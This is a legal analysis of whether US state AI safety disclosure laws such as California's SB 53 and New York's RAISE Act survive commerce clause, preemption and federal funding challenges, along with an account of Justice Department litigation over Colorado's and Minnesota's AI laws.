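Neither would have a good discrimination claim, because the act imposes the same duties wherever a developer is based. Several of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are based in California, so a law that burdens large developers is a poor way to protect local business. New York has fewer large developers, and nearly all the burden of the RAISE Act may fall on out-of-state companies. But the burden of Maryland's ban on oil companies running gas stations also fell on out-of-state companies, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

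Extraterritoriality is a bigger problem for the state when it regulates the Seattle company. California can ask about a model that the company sells to Californians, just as it can ask how a farmer raised the pork sold in its shops. It can also consider out-of-state facts when deciding who is covered. Many legal tests do this, including the 10²⁶ threshold, which counts computing done anywhere. In *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a commerce clause challenge to California's refusal to grant cardroom licenses to people who owned more than 1 percent of a casino-style gambling business, even one in another state.

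The duty to summarize risks from internal use is the hardest to defend. The Seattle company might use an unreleased model only to write software in its own offices, and no Californian would buy or use it. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no territorial limit, so the company would apparently still have to report to California. The company could compare this requirement to the Illinois takeover law, which regulated transactions outside the state. California could reply that it requires information but does not control how the company uses the model, and that a model that escaped the company's control in Seattle could cause harm in California.

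A court could avoid the problem by interpreting the act narrowly. California courts presume that the legislature does not intend a statute to operate outside the state unless it makes that intention clear. New York reduced the risk by limiting the RAISE Act to models with a link to the state, which would exclude the unreleased model.

The San Francisco company has a weaker objection because it uses the model in California, so the state is regulating conduct within its own territory even if the company's data centers are in Texas. *Sam Francis* would help the company only if the state tried to control a transaction elsewhere just because the company was based in California. Requiring a report about testing in Texas does not set the terms of any transaction there.

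Both acts also require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, which comes closer to controlling conduct than a reporting duty does. If the Seattle company promised to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skipped a test, California could seek a penalty for conduct in Washington. But the company wrote the promise itself and published it to customers everywhere, including California.

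### A Pike example with hypothetical figures

A developer would need evidence of costs to win under *Pike*. Perault and Ramaswamy cite only one cost estimate for a state AI bill. It covers costs to local governments from AB 1018, a different California proposal. The figures below are hypothetical.

Suppose ten developers must publish frameworks, and each spends $2 million a year on writing them, assessing risks and filing reports. Each would have spent $1.5 million of that anyway because it already publishes a safety policy voluntarily, so the law adds $500,000 per company, or $5 million in total. If each company's revenue is just over the $500 million threshold for these duties, the added cost is about 0.1 percent of their combined revenue. The pork producers alleged a 9.2 percent increase in production costs, and four of the five justices in the majority still thought they had not shown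 a substantial burden.

A court would probably stop there. If it continued, it would have to estimate the benefit to California. Suppose an incident would cause $1 billion in property damage, a quarter of it in California. If the law reduced the annual chance of such an incident by two percentage points, it would save Californians an average of $5 million a year. For a $50 billion catastrophe, a reduction of 0.04 percentage points would save the same amount. Counting deaths and injuries would make the benefit larger.

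Nobody knows whether publishing a framework reduces the risk by two percentage points, by 0.04 or not at all. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, argue that judges almost never have the data to do this weighing well. They are probably right, but the lack of data would usually help the state, because under *Pike* the challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive, whereas in a First Amendment case the state has to justify its law. The break-even point also understates the state's advantage, since a law's costs can somewhat exceed its benefits without being *clearly* excessive.

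A developer would do better to prove harms beyond the cost of paperwork. Roberts was willing to count such harms in *Ross*, including worse health for pigs. Perault and Ramaswamy suggest that mandatory work on catastrophic risk could take staff away from more routine safety problems. A developer might also show that preparing a state's report delayed a release across the country. Either claim would need evidence from the developer's records, and the state could point out that developers already produce system cards before many releases.

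### Why different forms are not like different mudguards

Differing state laws are most harmful when a company can't obey all of them at once. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards, while Arkansas required straight ones. The new mudguards cost only about $30 per truck, but a truck traveling between the two states might have to stop for two to four hours to change them, and the work could be dangerous. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule.

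California and New York have different rules for reporting a critical safety incident, but a developer can satisfy both by sending its two reports within New York's shorter deadline. A framework detailed enough for New York will usually satisfy California too. Filing the second form adds some burden, but it does not prevent the developer from offering the model in both states.

Incompatible design rules would be much stronger evidence. Suppose one state required every model to refuse questions about medication doses and another banned such refusals. A company that runs its own chatbot could try to give different answers in different states, but a developer that releases its model's weights could not, because it has no control over where people run the copies.

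Reporting rules could conflict in the same way if one state ordered a developer to publish information that another ordered it to keep secret. SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely avoid this by letting developers redact published documents to comply with other laws. Filing fifty separate forms would still be expensive, and in *Healy* the Supreme Court said courts should consider what would happen if many states passed similar laws. But developers could reuse most of the information, so a challenger would have to show more than the number of forms.

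The mudguard comparison fits better if states start to dictate the work behind a report. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. If another state required auditors to use a different testing procedure, a developer might have to run two sets of tests on every model, which would be costly but possible. If one state's procedure prohibited a step that the other required, the developer could not comply with both, just as truckers could not use the same mudguards to meet two states' conflicting rules.

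## Can the president or a federal agency override state AI laws without Congress?

The president alone can't override a state law. He can use an executive order only to direct how federal officials use powers they already have. A state law stays in force unless a federal statute displaces it, an agency does so with authority from Congress, or a court blocks it. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered several agencies to use their powers against state AI laws, including laws that compel disclosure. None of these agencies appears to have displaced a state law by early December 2026, and none has clear authority to displace SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

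### When a president's decision can displace state law

President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president that power.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) applied similar reasoning to a conflict with state law. An international court had found that the United States violated the treaty rights of Mexican nationals on death row, and President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect to the ruling. His instruction conflicted with a Texas rule against repeated challenges to a conviction. The Supreme Court held that Bush could not override the Texas rule, because Congress had not made the international ruling enforceable in American courts.

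The administration's best precedent is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which also concerned a disclosure law. California required insurers to reveal details of policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945 so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. The president had agreed with Germany and other countries to handle such claims through a voluntary international process. The Court struck down the California law 5–4 because it interfered with that foreign policy.

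Trump's order describes AI as a race with foreign adversaries, so the administration could also argue that state safety laws interfere with foreign policy. But the order does not carry out an agreement with any foreign government, and in *Medellín* the Court confined cases like *Garamendi* to a narrow set of agreements settling claims against foreigners. If a general wish to compete with China were enough, a president could displace almost any state law that raised a company's costs.

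### What the order says about disclosure

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigns tasks to federal officials, including creating a Justice Department task force to sue states. It does not declare any state law invalid.

| Who acts | What the order requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
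| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws | Start within 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law on deception preempts state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for some leftover broadband money, as far as federal law allows | 11 March 2026 |
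| All agencies | Assess whether they can put similar conditions on their discretionary grants | None |

The order requires Commerce's evaluation to identify state laws that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The words "disclose or report" cover confidential filings as well as public documents, so Commerce could consider every reporting duty in SB 53. However, the order names only Colorado's AI act, and Trump signed the order eight days before New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act.

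The order treats some state disclosure laws as likely violations of the First Amendment, yet it directs the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard. The First Amendment limits the federal government at least as much as the states. If a state can't constitutionally make a developer publish its view of catastrophic risk, neither can a federal agency. The administration can avoid this contradiction by objecting only to particular duties, such as publishing forecasts, and proposing a federal standard limited to facts.

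### The Commerce Department's list

Commerce missed its deadline to publish the evaluation. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that it was one of three overdue items, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) wrote in June that it was still unpublished. Commerce does not appear to have published it since.

The list would probably be lawful because it would do very little by itself. A federal department may call a state law burdensome or unconstitutional, but the state can keep enforcing it. The law firm ZwillGen wrote in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that state AI laws "remain enforceable" unless a court or Congress acts. A judge hearing a First Amendment challenge to SB 53 would not have to defer to Commerce's opinion.

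Supporters want to use the list to set priorities. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, members of the House told Commerce that conflicting state rules threaten American leadership in AI, and that general laws already protect consumers from many of AI's risks. Those may be good reasons for Congress to legislate, but they do not give Commerce the power to invalidate a state law. The list would have an effect mainly through other parts of the order, since it would start the period in which the FCC must act and determine which states risk losing grants.

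### Could the FCC adopt a disclosure standard that preempts state laws?

The FCC regulates interstate communication by wire and radio. The day after Trump signed the order, FCC chair Brendan Carr said the agency would begin work on the standard (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). But the FCC's 90-day period starts when the Commerce list is published, so it has apparently not begun.

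The agency had already begun a related inquiry in September 2025, asking whether state AI laws delay construction of communications networks. It looked to Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets it preempt state laws that prevent companies from providing telecommunications services. Carr, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations*, argued that the FCC can step in if a state law prohibits the deployment of "modern infrastructure". That argument could succeed against a state law that banned phone companies from using AI to run their networks.

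Section 253 seems hard to apply to SB 53, since a developer's safety framework does not stop anyone from building a telecommunications network. Attorneys general from 23 jurisdictions made a broader version of this objection in December 2025. They wrote that the FCC had never suggested that Section 253 let it regulate "state oversight of decisions made by software", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*. They also listed state AI laws on topics like rent-setting and consumer scams, and said that none was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*.

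The Supreme Court rejected a much more modest claim of FCC power in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC had told states how quickly phone companies could write off the cost of their equipment, even when states were setting prices for local calls. Faster write-offs raised bills in the short run, so some states preferred slower ones. The FCC argued that the states' methods would frustrate its policy of encouraging competition and new technology. The Court sided with the states because Congress had reserved local service to them. It added that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it power, and that an agency's own policy goals can't substitute for that grant.

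The administration can distinguish that case because Congress has never reserved AI to the states. It would still need a statute that gives the FCC authority over AI developers, and the Communications Act does not mention AI models.

*Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) is another obstacle to agency preemption. In 2018, the FCC reclassified broadband as an "information service", a category over which it has much less authority. It also repealed its net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and barred states from adopting their own. The D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules, reasoning that the FCC cannot preempt state law where it lacks authority to regulate. The Ninth Circuit later relied on similar reasoning to let California enforce its own net neutrality law, and in 2024 the Second Circuit upheld a New York law on broadband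 prices. The Ninth and Second Circuits would also hear appeals over California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, respectively.

Part of *Mozilla* helps the FCC, because the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule that made internet providers disclose how they manage traffic, even though the FCC had given up most of its power over them. The agency had relied on its duty to report to Congress on barriers to entering communications markets. It might try to justify an AI disclosure standard as another way to gather information for those reports. But the traffic rule covered companies that sell internet access, which the FCC plainly oversees, while AI developers use the internet to reach their customers, as banks and newspapers do.

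The D.C. Circuit refused to extend the FCC's authority in this way in *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005). The agency had required television sets to recognize a signal that restricted copying, and the court held that it had no general authority over what a device does after receiving a broadcast. A laboratory's test of whether an AI model can help design a pathogen is even further from the transmission of a signal. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also have to decide for themselves what a statute means, so the FCC can't rely on a court accepting its reading of its powers just because it is reasonable.

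### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

The FTC's part of the order has progressed furthest. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–0 to publish a proposed policy statement and asked for comments by the end of the month (FTC, 2026). It appears not to have issued a final version as of early December.

The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have led people to expect systems that try to answer accurately, so a company deceives users if it secretly trains a model to slant factual answers toward an ideological goal. Ordinary errors do not count as deception. A company can avoid liability by telling users what the model aims to do, but a notice buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

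The FTC then argues that a company can't excuse such deception by saying that a state required it. Its main example is Colorado's revised act, which the agency says could make developers liable when customers' use of their products leads to discriminatory outcomes. The FTC concedes that Section 5 does not expressly preempt state law, so it relies on conflict preemption.

The FTC has a strong argument for preemption in an extreme case. If a state ordered a developer to alter a hiring tool's scores and forbade it to tell employers, the developer could not obey both the state and Section 5, so the federal statute would prevail. But a state law that lets the developer explain the change creates no such conflict. The FTC would then have to argue that the law is an obstacle to Section 5 because it pushes developers to make changes they can't easily explain to users.

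Even the International Center for Law & Economics, a critic of broad state laws, did not accept this theory. It told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also comply with the FTC Act, and it considered the obstacle argument even weaker. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, had said in March that earlier FTC policy statements summarized settled law. The FTC's AI cases appear to have produced no decision on the merits that it could summarize.

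The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) and two other advocacy groups argued in a joint comment that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by having the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. The State Attorneys General (2026) said the proposal wrongly assumes that a model's outputs are neutral and reliable to begin with.

Even a final policy statement would not have the force of law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had declared that its approval of a drug label preempted state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight and allowed a patient's claim. The FTC could try to write a binding rule instead, but in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), the D.C. Circuit struck down an FTC rule against state restrictions on optometrists because the FTC Act gives the agency power over persons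 and companies, not over states making law.

The FTC's theory barely applies to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Neither act requires a developer to change a model's answers, and both forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents and describes that safeguard in its framework, the required disclosure makes the refusals less likely to deceive anyone.

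### Can the government withhold broadband money?

Grant conditions work differently from preemption, because a state that turns down the money keeps its law. The order focuses on the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with more than $42 billion. About $21 billion remained after the Commerce Department told states to choose cheaper projects. Under the program's original rules, states could spend leftover money on related purposes such as job training and telehealth. The order calls this money "non-deployment funds" and directs Commerce to deny it to states with onerous AI laws.

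The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of Commerce that runs the program, delayed its guidance in March 2026. In September it let states use some of the money to connect homes that the first round had missed, but StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds* reported that it left other uses for later. The next guidance could take months. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) listed maximum periods for the steps of the new round that total 277 days, which would end around June 2027. No state appears to have lost broadband money over an AI law yet.

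California accepted $1.4 billion from the program in November 2026, despite a dispute over other conditions. Consumer advocates feared the terms would undermine the state's net neutrality law and other telecom rules (Neenan, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, 2026). The state's utilities commission wrote to Commerce that the terms were vague and did not override state law, but the administration gave the letter little weight (Neenan, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, 2026). A state that objects to the terms after signing may therefore face a dispute over what it agreed to.

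The Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, so an agency needs authority from Congress before it can attach a condition to a grant. The order cites a BEAD provision that lists permitted uses of the money and allows others that NTIA considers necessary to the program's goals. The administration could argue that this lets NTIA decide who receives money for optional uses, and that inconsistent AI rules make broadband networks less valuable. But the provision is about how a state spends its grant, and it does not obviously let NTIA punish a state for an unrelated law.

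The history of the AI moratorium makes that reading harder to defend. In June 2025, senators proposed requiring states that took BEAD money to stop regulating AI for ten years, a plan Senator Maria Cantwell criticized in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The plan would have amended the statute, which suggests its supporters thought the existing text was not enough. The Senate then dropped the moratorium almost unanimously. Courts hesitate to infer much from a failed proposal, but it is awkward for an agency to impose by notice roughly what the Senate refused to enact.

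The two most relevant federal appeals courts, which cover California and New York, have treated such conditions differently. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit ruled against an order to withhold grants from cities that limited their help with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorized the condition. Like the 2025 order, that order told officials to act consistently with the law, but the court held that this wording did not make it lawful. In 2020, the Second Circuit upheld immigration conditions on a police grant after finding that Congress had given the attorney general enough authority to impose them. New York would therefore have less helpful precedent than California, though both courts would have to start with the text of the BEAD statute.

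If a court found that authority, it would then apply the test from *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld Congress's decision to withhold 5 percent of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Under *Dole*, a funding condition must be clear, relate to the program's purpose, and not coerce the state.

Coercion would be the states' weakest argument. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), Congress had threatened to take away all of a state's Medicaid money, often more than 10 percent of its budget, unless the state expanded the program. The Court called the threat "a gun to the head". South Dakota, by contrast, had stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget. California's entire $1.4 billion BEAD award is also less than half of one percent of its annual budget, which exceeds $300 billion, and the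 order threatens only the award's non-deployment funds.

States have better arguments on clarity and purpose. They can't know whether they are accepting a condition about "onerous" laws until Commerce identifies those laws, and the Court has said since *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981) that Congress may not surprise states with conditions after they accept the money. As for purpose, the drinking age in *Dole* affected how safely people drove on the highways Congress was paying for. A duty to report a dangerous AI model has no comparable effect on whether a rural house gets an internet connection.

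The instruction to assess other discretionary grants could put much more money at risk. States might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce their AI laws while they receive a grant. Each agency would need authority under its own statute to impose this condition, so states could win some disputes and lose others. If California signed such an agreement, it might have to stop enforcing SB 53 for several years even though no federal law had preempted it.

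### Does an existing statute already preempt disclosure laws?

The most promising existing statute is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, because it expressly bars liability under inconsistent state laws. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable.

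X Corp. relied on the second protection to challenge AB 587, California's content-moderation reporting law. It argued that the state could fine a platform for describing its moderation badly, and could use the threat of fines to influence what the platform removed. The argument was serious because a regulator that examines every moderation decision can discourage some of them without banning any. Judge William Shubb rejected it because AB 587 imposed liability for failing to make a proper report, not for removing or keeping a post. The Ninth Circuit then decided X's appeal on First Amendment grounds.

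Section 230 is even less useful against SB 53. A safety framework is the developer's own statement about its own model, so a penalty for failing to publish one does not treat the developer as the publisher of someone else's words. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *HomeAway v. City of Santa Monica* (2019), which let the city prohibit websites from processing bookings for unlicensed holiday rentals because that duty concerned the websites' own transactions, not the listings hosts had written. Developers may have a better Section 230 defense when someone sues over a model's answers, though a court would first have to decide whether the answers come from "another" person.

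Other federal statutes could preempt a disclosure in a particular case. The Atomic Energy Act, for instance, restricts who may receive information about the design of nuclear weapons. If a developer's test results contained such information, the developer could not lawfully send it to a state emergency office that lacked clearance. The federal law would override the state's requirement to report that information, but the developer would still have to report the rest.

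### Why the White House Accord does not displace state law

On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence" (the administration's term for all AI), a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

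These commitments overlap with state law, especially the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. But a company's voluntary promise is not federal law, so the Supremacy Clause does not give it priority over a state statute. The Supreme Court said in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988) that preemption must be based on a constitutional text or a federal statute. The agreements in *Garamendi* were with foreign governments, while the Accord is with companies that the states already regulate.

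A developer might argue that the federal government has deliberately chosen cooperation over regulation, and that state mandates obstruct that choice. The Court accepted a similar argument in *Geier*, the airbag case, but the federal choice in that case was part of a safety standard that Congress had authorized regulators to issue. A company can also keep its promises under the Accord while obeying SB 53, since hiring an auditor does not prevent it from publishing a framework or reporting an incident.

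## Has the Justice Department sued states over AI laws, and on what grounds?

As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued any state on its own over an AI law. It has joined one private suit, xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI act, arguing that the act violates the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee. It has also filed a brief in xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law. Neither case concerns SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and the equal protection argument would be almost useless against them.

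### The AI Litigation Task Force

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a group to challenge state AI laws. Attorney General Pam Bondi created it on 9 January 2026 in a memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Its "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the administration's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The memo lists three grounds: that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

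The members came from the department's leadership offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division. They had to consult White House advisers about which state laws to challenge, so the choice was partly political from the start.

A new Super Intelligence Task Force is to absorb the existing Task Force, according to an internal memo of 13 October 2026. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Nextgov report on the memo. The department announced the new group on 5 November. Its main work is prosecuting people, companies and foreign states that use AI for crimes such as fraud, and challenging state laws is one of its other tasks. On 3 December, the department issued guidance on how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026).

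### What xAI objects to in Colorado's act

Colorado passed its AI act, SB 24-205, in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring, lending and housing. xAI sued Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the act was due to take effect.

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the duties of developers, not those of the businesses that use AI to make decisions. A developer had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as race, age or disability. It also had to make disclosures to three audiences:

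- **Business customers and other developers:** how it had tested the system for discrimination, how it had checked its training data for bias, and what it had done to reduce the risks.
- **The public:** a summary on its website of how it manages those risks.
- **The attorney general:** known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, within 90 days of learning that the system had caused discrimination or probably had.

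Each violation could cost $20,000. The website summary closely resembles SB 53's safety framework because in both, a developer must explain how it manages a risk the state has defined.

xAI brought six claims under four parts of the Constitution. Its main First Amendment claim is that choosing training data and tuning a model are forms of expression, so the duty of care would force it to change what its chatbot Grok says. The complaint describes one technique for reducing bias, which is to add "she worked as an engineer" to training data that already contains "he worked as an engineer". xAI also says the act favors a viewpoint, because it exempts the use of AI to expand a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Colorado could answer that the act covers only treatment that is already unlawful, and that inviting more people to apply is different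 from deciding whom to hire.

In a separate First Amendment claim against the disclosures, xAI argues that the Constitution protects speakers from having to state unwelcome facts as much as opinions. That argument is too broad for commercial speech, where courts often let states require companies to disclose facts about their products. xAI has a stronger argument against the website summary, which would require it to describe its work using a concept of discrimination that it rejects. The Ninth Circuit objected to a similar requirement in *X Corp.* However, appeals from Colorado go to the Tenth Circuit, so a ruling there would not bind courts in California or New York.

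The commerce claim relies on the act's reach. The act protects Colorado residents wherever they are, and xAI has no offices in the state. If a Coloradan applied for a job in Texas and the employer used Grok to screen applications, the act might govern xAI's conduct even though both companies were outside Colorado. xAI also argues that the act's costs far outweigh its local benefits.

The other claims are that the act is too vague and that it violates equal protection by approving some kinds of discrimination. The vagueness claim concerns terms such as "high-risk" and "historical discrimination". The attorney general could clarify these terms by writing rules, but xAI considers that a defect in itself because the official who enforces the act would decide what it means.

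The complaint cites Colorado officials' own doubts about the act. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" and warned about a patchwork of state rules, and Weiser said in August 2025 that the act was "really problematic" and "needs to be fixed". These statements show that the act was unpopular with the people who had to carry it out, but they are not evidence that it is unconstitutional.

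### Why the federal government chose equal protection

The United States joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April 2026. The National Law Review called this the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December order.

According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the federal government is challenging the act because it requires companies to prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes between groups and because it exempts some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

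Suppose a lender's software approves 60 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants, although nobody designed it to consider race. A developer worried about liability might adjust the software to narrow the gap. The department says this adjustment amounts to treating people differently because of race. In its filing, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department warns that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

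The Supreme Court raised a related concern in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), saying that liability based only on statistical differences could push people toward racial quotas and raise serious constitutional questions. It still allowed claims over unintentional discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, with safeguards such as letting a defendant show a valid reason for its policy. Colorado could argue that a duty of "reasonable care" leaves room for the same safeguards.

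Raising equal protection also let the department intervene under the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The act allows the United States to join an existing lawsuit over a denial of equal protection based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico relied on that statute in granting the request the same day. The statute does not cover First Amendment or commerce claims, and the department left those to xAI. The federal government has therefore not asked the Colorado court to hold that compelled AI disclosures violate the First Amendment, although its December order suggested that some do.

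### How Colorado responded

Weiser did not oppose the federal intervention and agreed to pause enforcement. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause on 27 April. Under the order, the attorney general may not investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order protects other companies as well as xAI, and it also covers any replacement act passed in the same legislative session.

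In May, the legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon explains in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* that the new law drops the "high-risk" category and most of the governance duties and focuses on consumer notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wrote in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the change might make some or all of the claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on those claims.

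The lawsuit may have added pressure, but it probably did not cause the rewrite by itself. Polis had convened a working group in October 2025. On 17 March 2026, three weeks before xAI sued, the group published a proposal to narrow the disclosures and remove the duty to reduce discrimination.

The case is still open. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the new law to request an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. The docket showed no such request as of 16 November 2026. LawFuel gives January 2027 as the new law's target date, though enforcement depends on the rules and the court. No judge has ruled on any of the constitutional claims, so the pause is not a precedent against state AI laws. If xAI dropped its equal protection claim because of the new law, the department might have trouble remaining in the case.

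### A more cautious filing in Minnesota

The department did less in Minnesota, which banned "nudification" tools, AI that creates sexual images of real people. xAI sued, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026) gives the filing date as 27 July 2026.

On 18 August, the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government comment on a case without becoming a party. The statement cited the December order and warned states against "excessive measures" that harm national and economic security, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It also said that Minnesota's ban is broader than federal law because it would cover an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. But the department took no position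 on whether the judge should block the law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

A company that refuses to generate the swimming-pool image obeys both laws, so the department would need to show that Congress meant to stop states from going further.

Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 September. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026), Frank found that xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm, and he did not decide the First Amendment question.

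### What the United States needs to sue a state

The United States can sue a state directly, but sovereign immunity generally bars private companies from doing so, which is why xAI had to sue Colorado's attorney general. The Justice Department would still need standing, a cause of action, and a federal law or right that the state has violated.

Standing requires a concrete injury. For the United States, this can be harm to federal property or operations. It can also be a violation of federal law, which the Supreme Court described as an injury to the government's "sovereignty" in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000). If SB 53 prevented a developer from carrying out a military contract, the department could point to an injury of its own. That is unlikely, because the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

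A cause of action is the legal authority to bring a particular claim. xAI relies on Section 1983, a civil rights statute that lets people sue state officials who violate their constitutional rights. When the United States claims that a state has silenced or compelled a private speaker, it is asserting someone else's rights. In *United States v. Mattson* (1979), the department sued over conditions at a Montana institution for people with intellectual disabilities. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case because Congress had not authorized the federal government to sue over the residents' constitutional rights. The next year, Congress authorized such suits for people in institutions. No comparable statute covers AI developers, so *Mattson* is a serious obstacle to a First Amendment suit by the federal government against SB 53.

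The department could try a broader theory. In 2021, it sued Texas over an abortion law that private citizens enforced, and a district judge allowed the suit partly because Texas had designed the law to avoid ordinary challenges. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the department could bring it. The district judge's reasoning would not easily apply to SB 53, because the state attorney general enforces the act and a developer can sue that official.

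Preemption and commerce claims are more promising on this point because they concern the federal government's own interests. The Supreme Court explained in *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015) that courts have traditional power to enjoin state officials who violate federal law. The department has often sued states this way, including in the *Arizona* immigration case. For a commerce claim, it could cite *In re Debs* (1895), which let the United States obtain an injunction against a railway strike that blocked the mail and interstate trade.

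The Justice Department would then have to show that the state had violated a statute, a valid regulation or the Constitution. Conflict with "national policy" is not enough, because an executive order can't displace state law by itself. Bondi's memo uses inconsistency with that policy to choose targets, but every ground it lists is a violation of law.

In 2018, the Justice Department sued California over its net neutrality law, relying on an FCC rule that barred such state laws. It dropped the suit in 2021 after a change of administration. The department appears to have no comparable federal rule to cite on AI safety disclosures.

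### Why SB 53 and the RAISE Act have not been targets

Nobody appears to have sued over either act as of 5 December 2026, although the press might not yet have reported a very recent complaint. The department does not seem to have explained why it has not sued.

The Justice Department's stated reasons for suing states apply unevenly to these acts. Bondi's memo says that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", but the heaviest duties in both acts fall only on large developers. In the Colorado press release, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate objected to laws that force models to "produce false results or promote ideological bias", but neither act does that. Shumate also said that success in AI depends on removing barriers to innovation. That reason could justify a challenge to almost any AI law, but it is a policy argument, not a legal one.

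Support from developers makes a suit less attractive. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying it preferred federal rules but that AI progress would not wait for Washington. In December, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both expressed support for New York's bill while calling for federal legislation. A company can support a law and later challenge part of it, but the department would find it harder to argue that these acts are crippling the industry when two leading companies have backed them.

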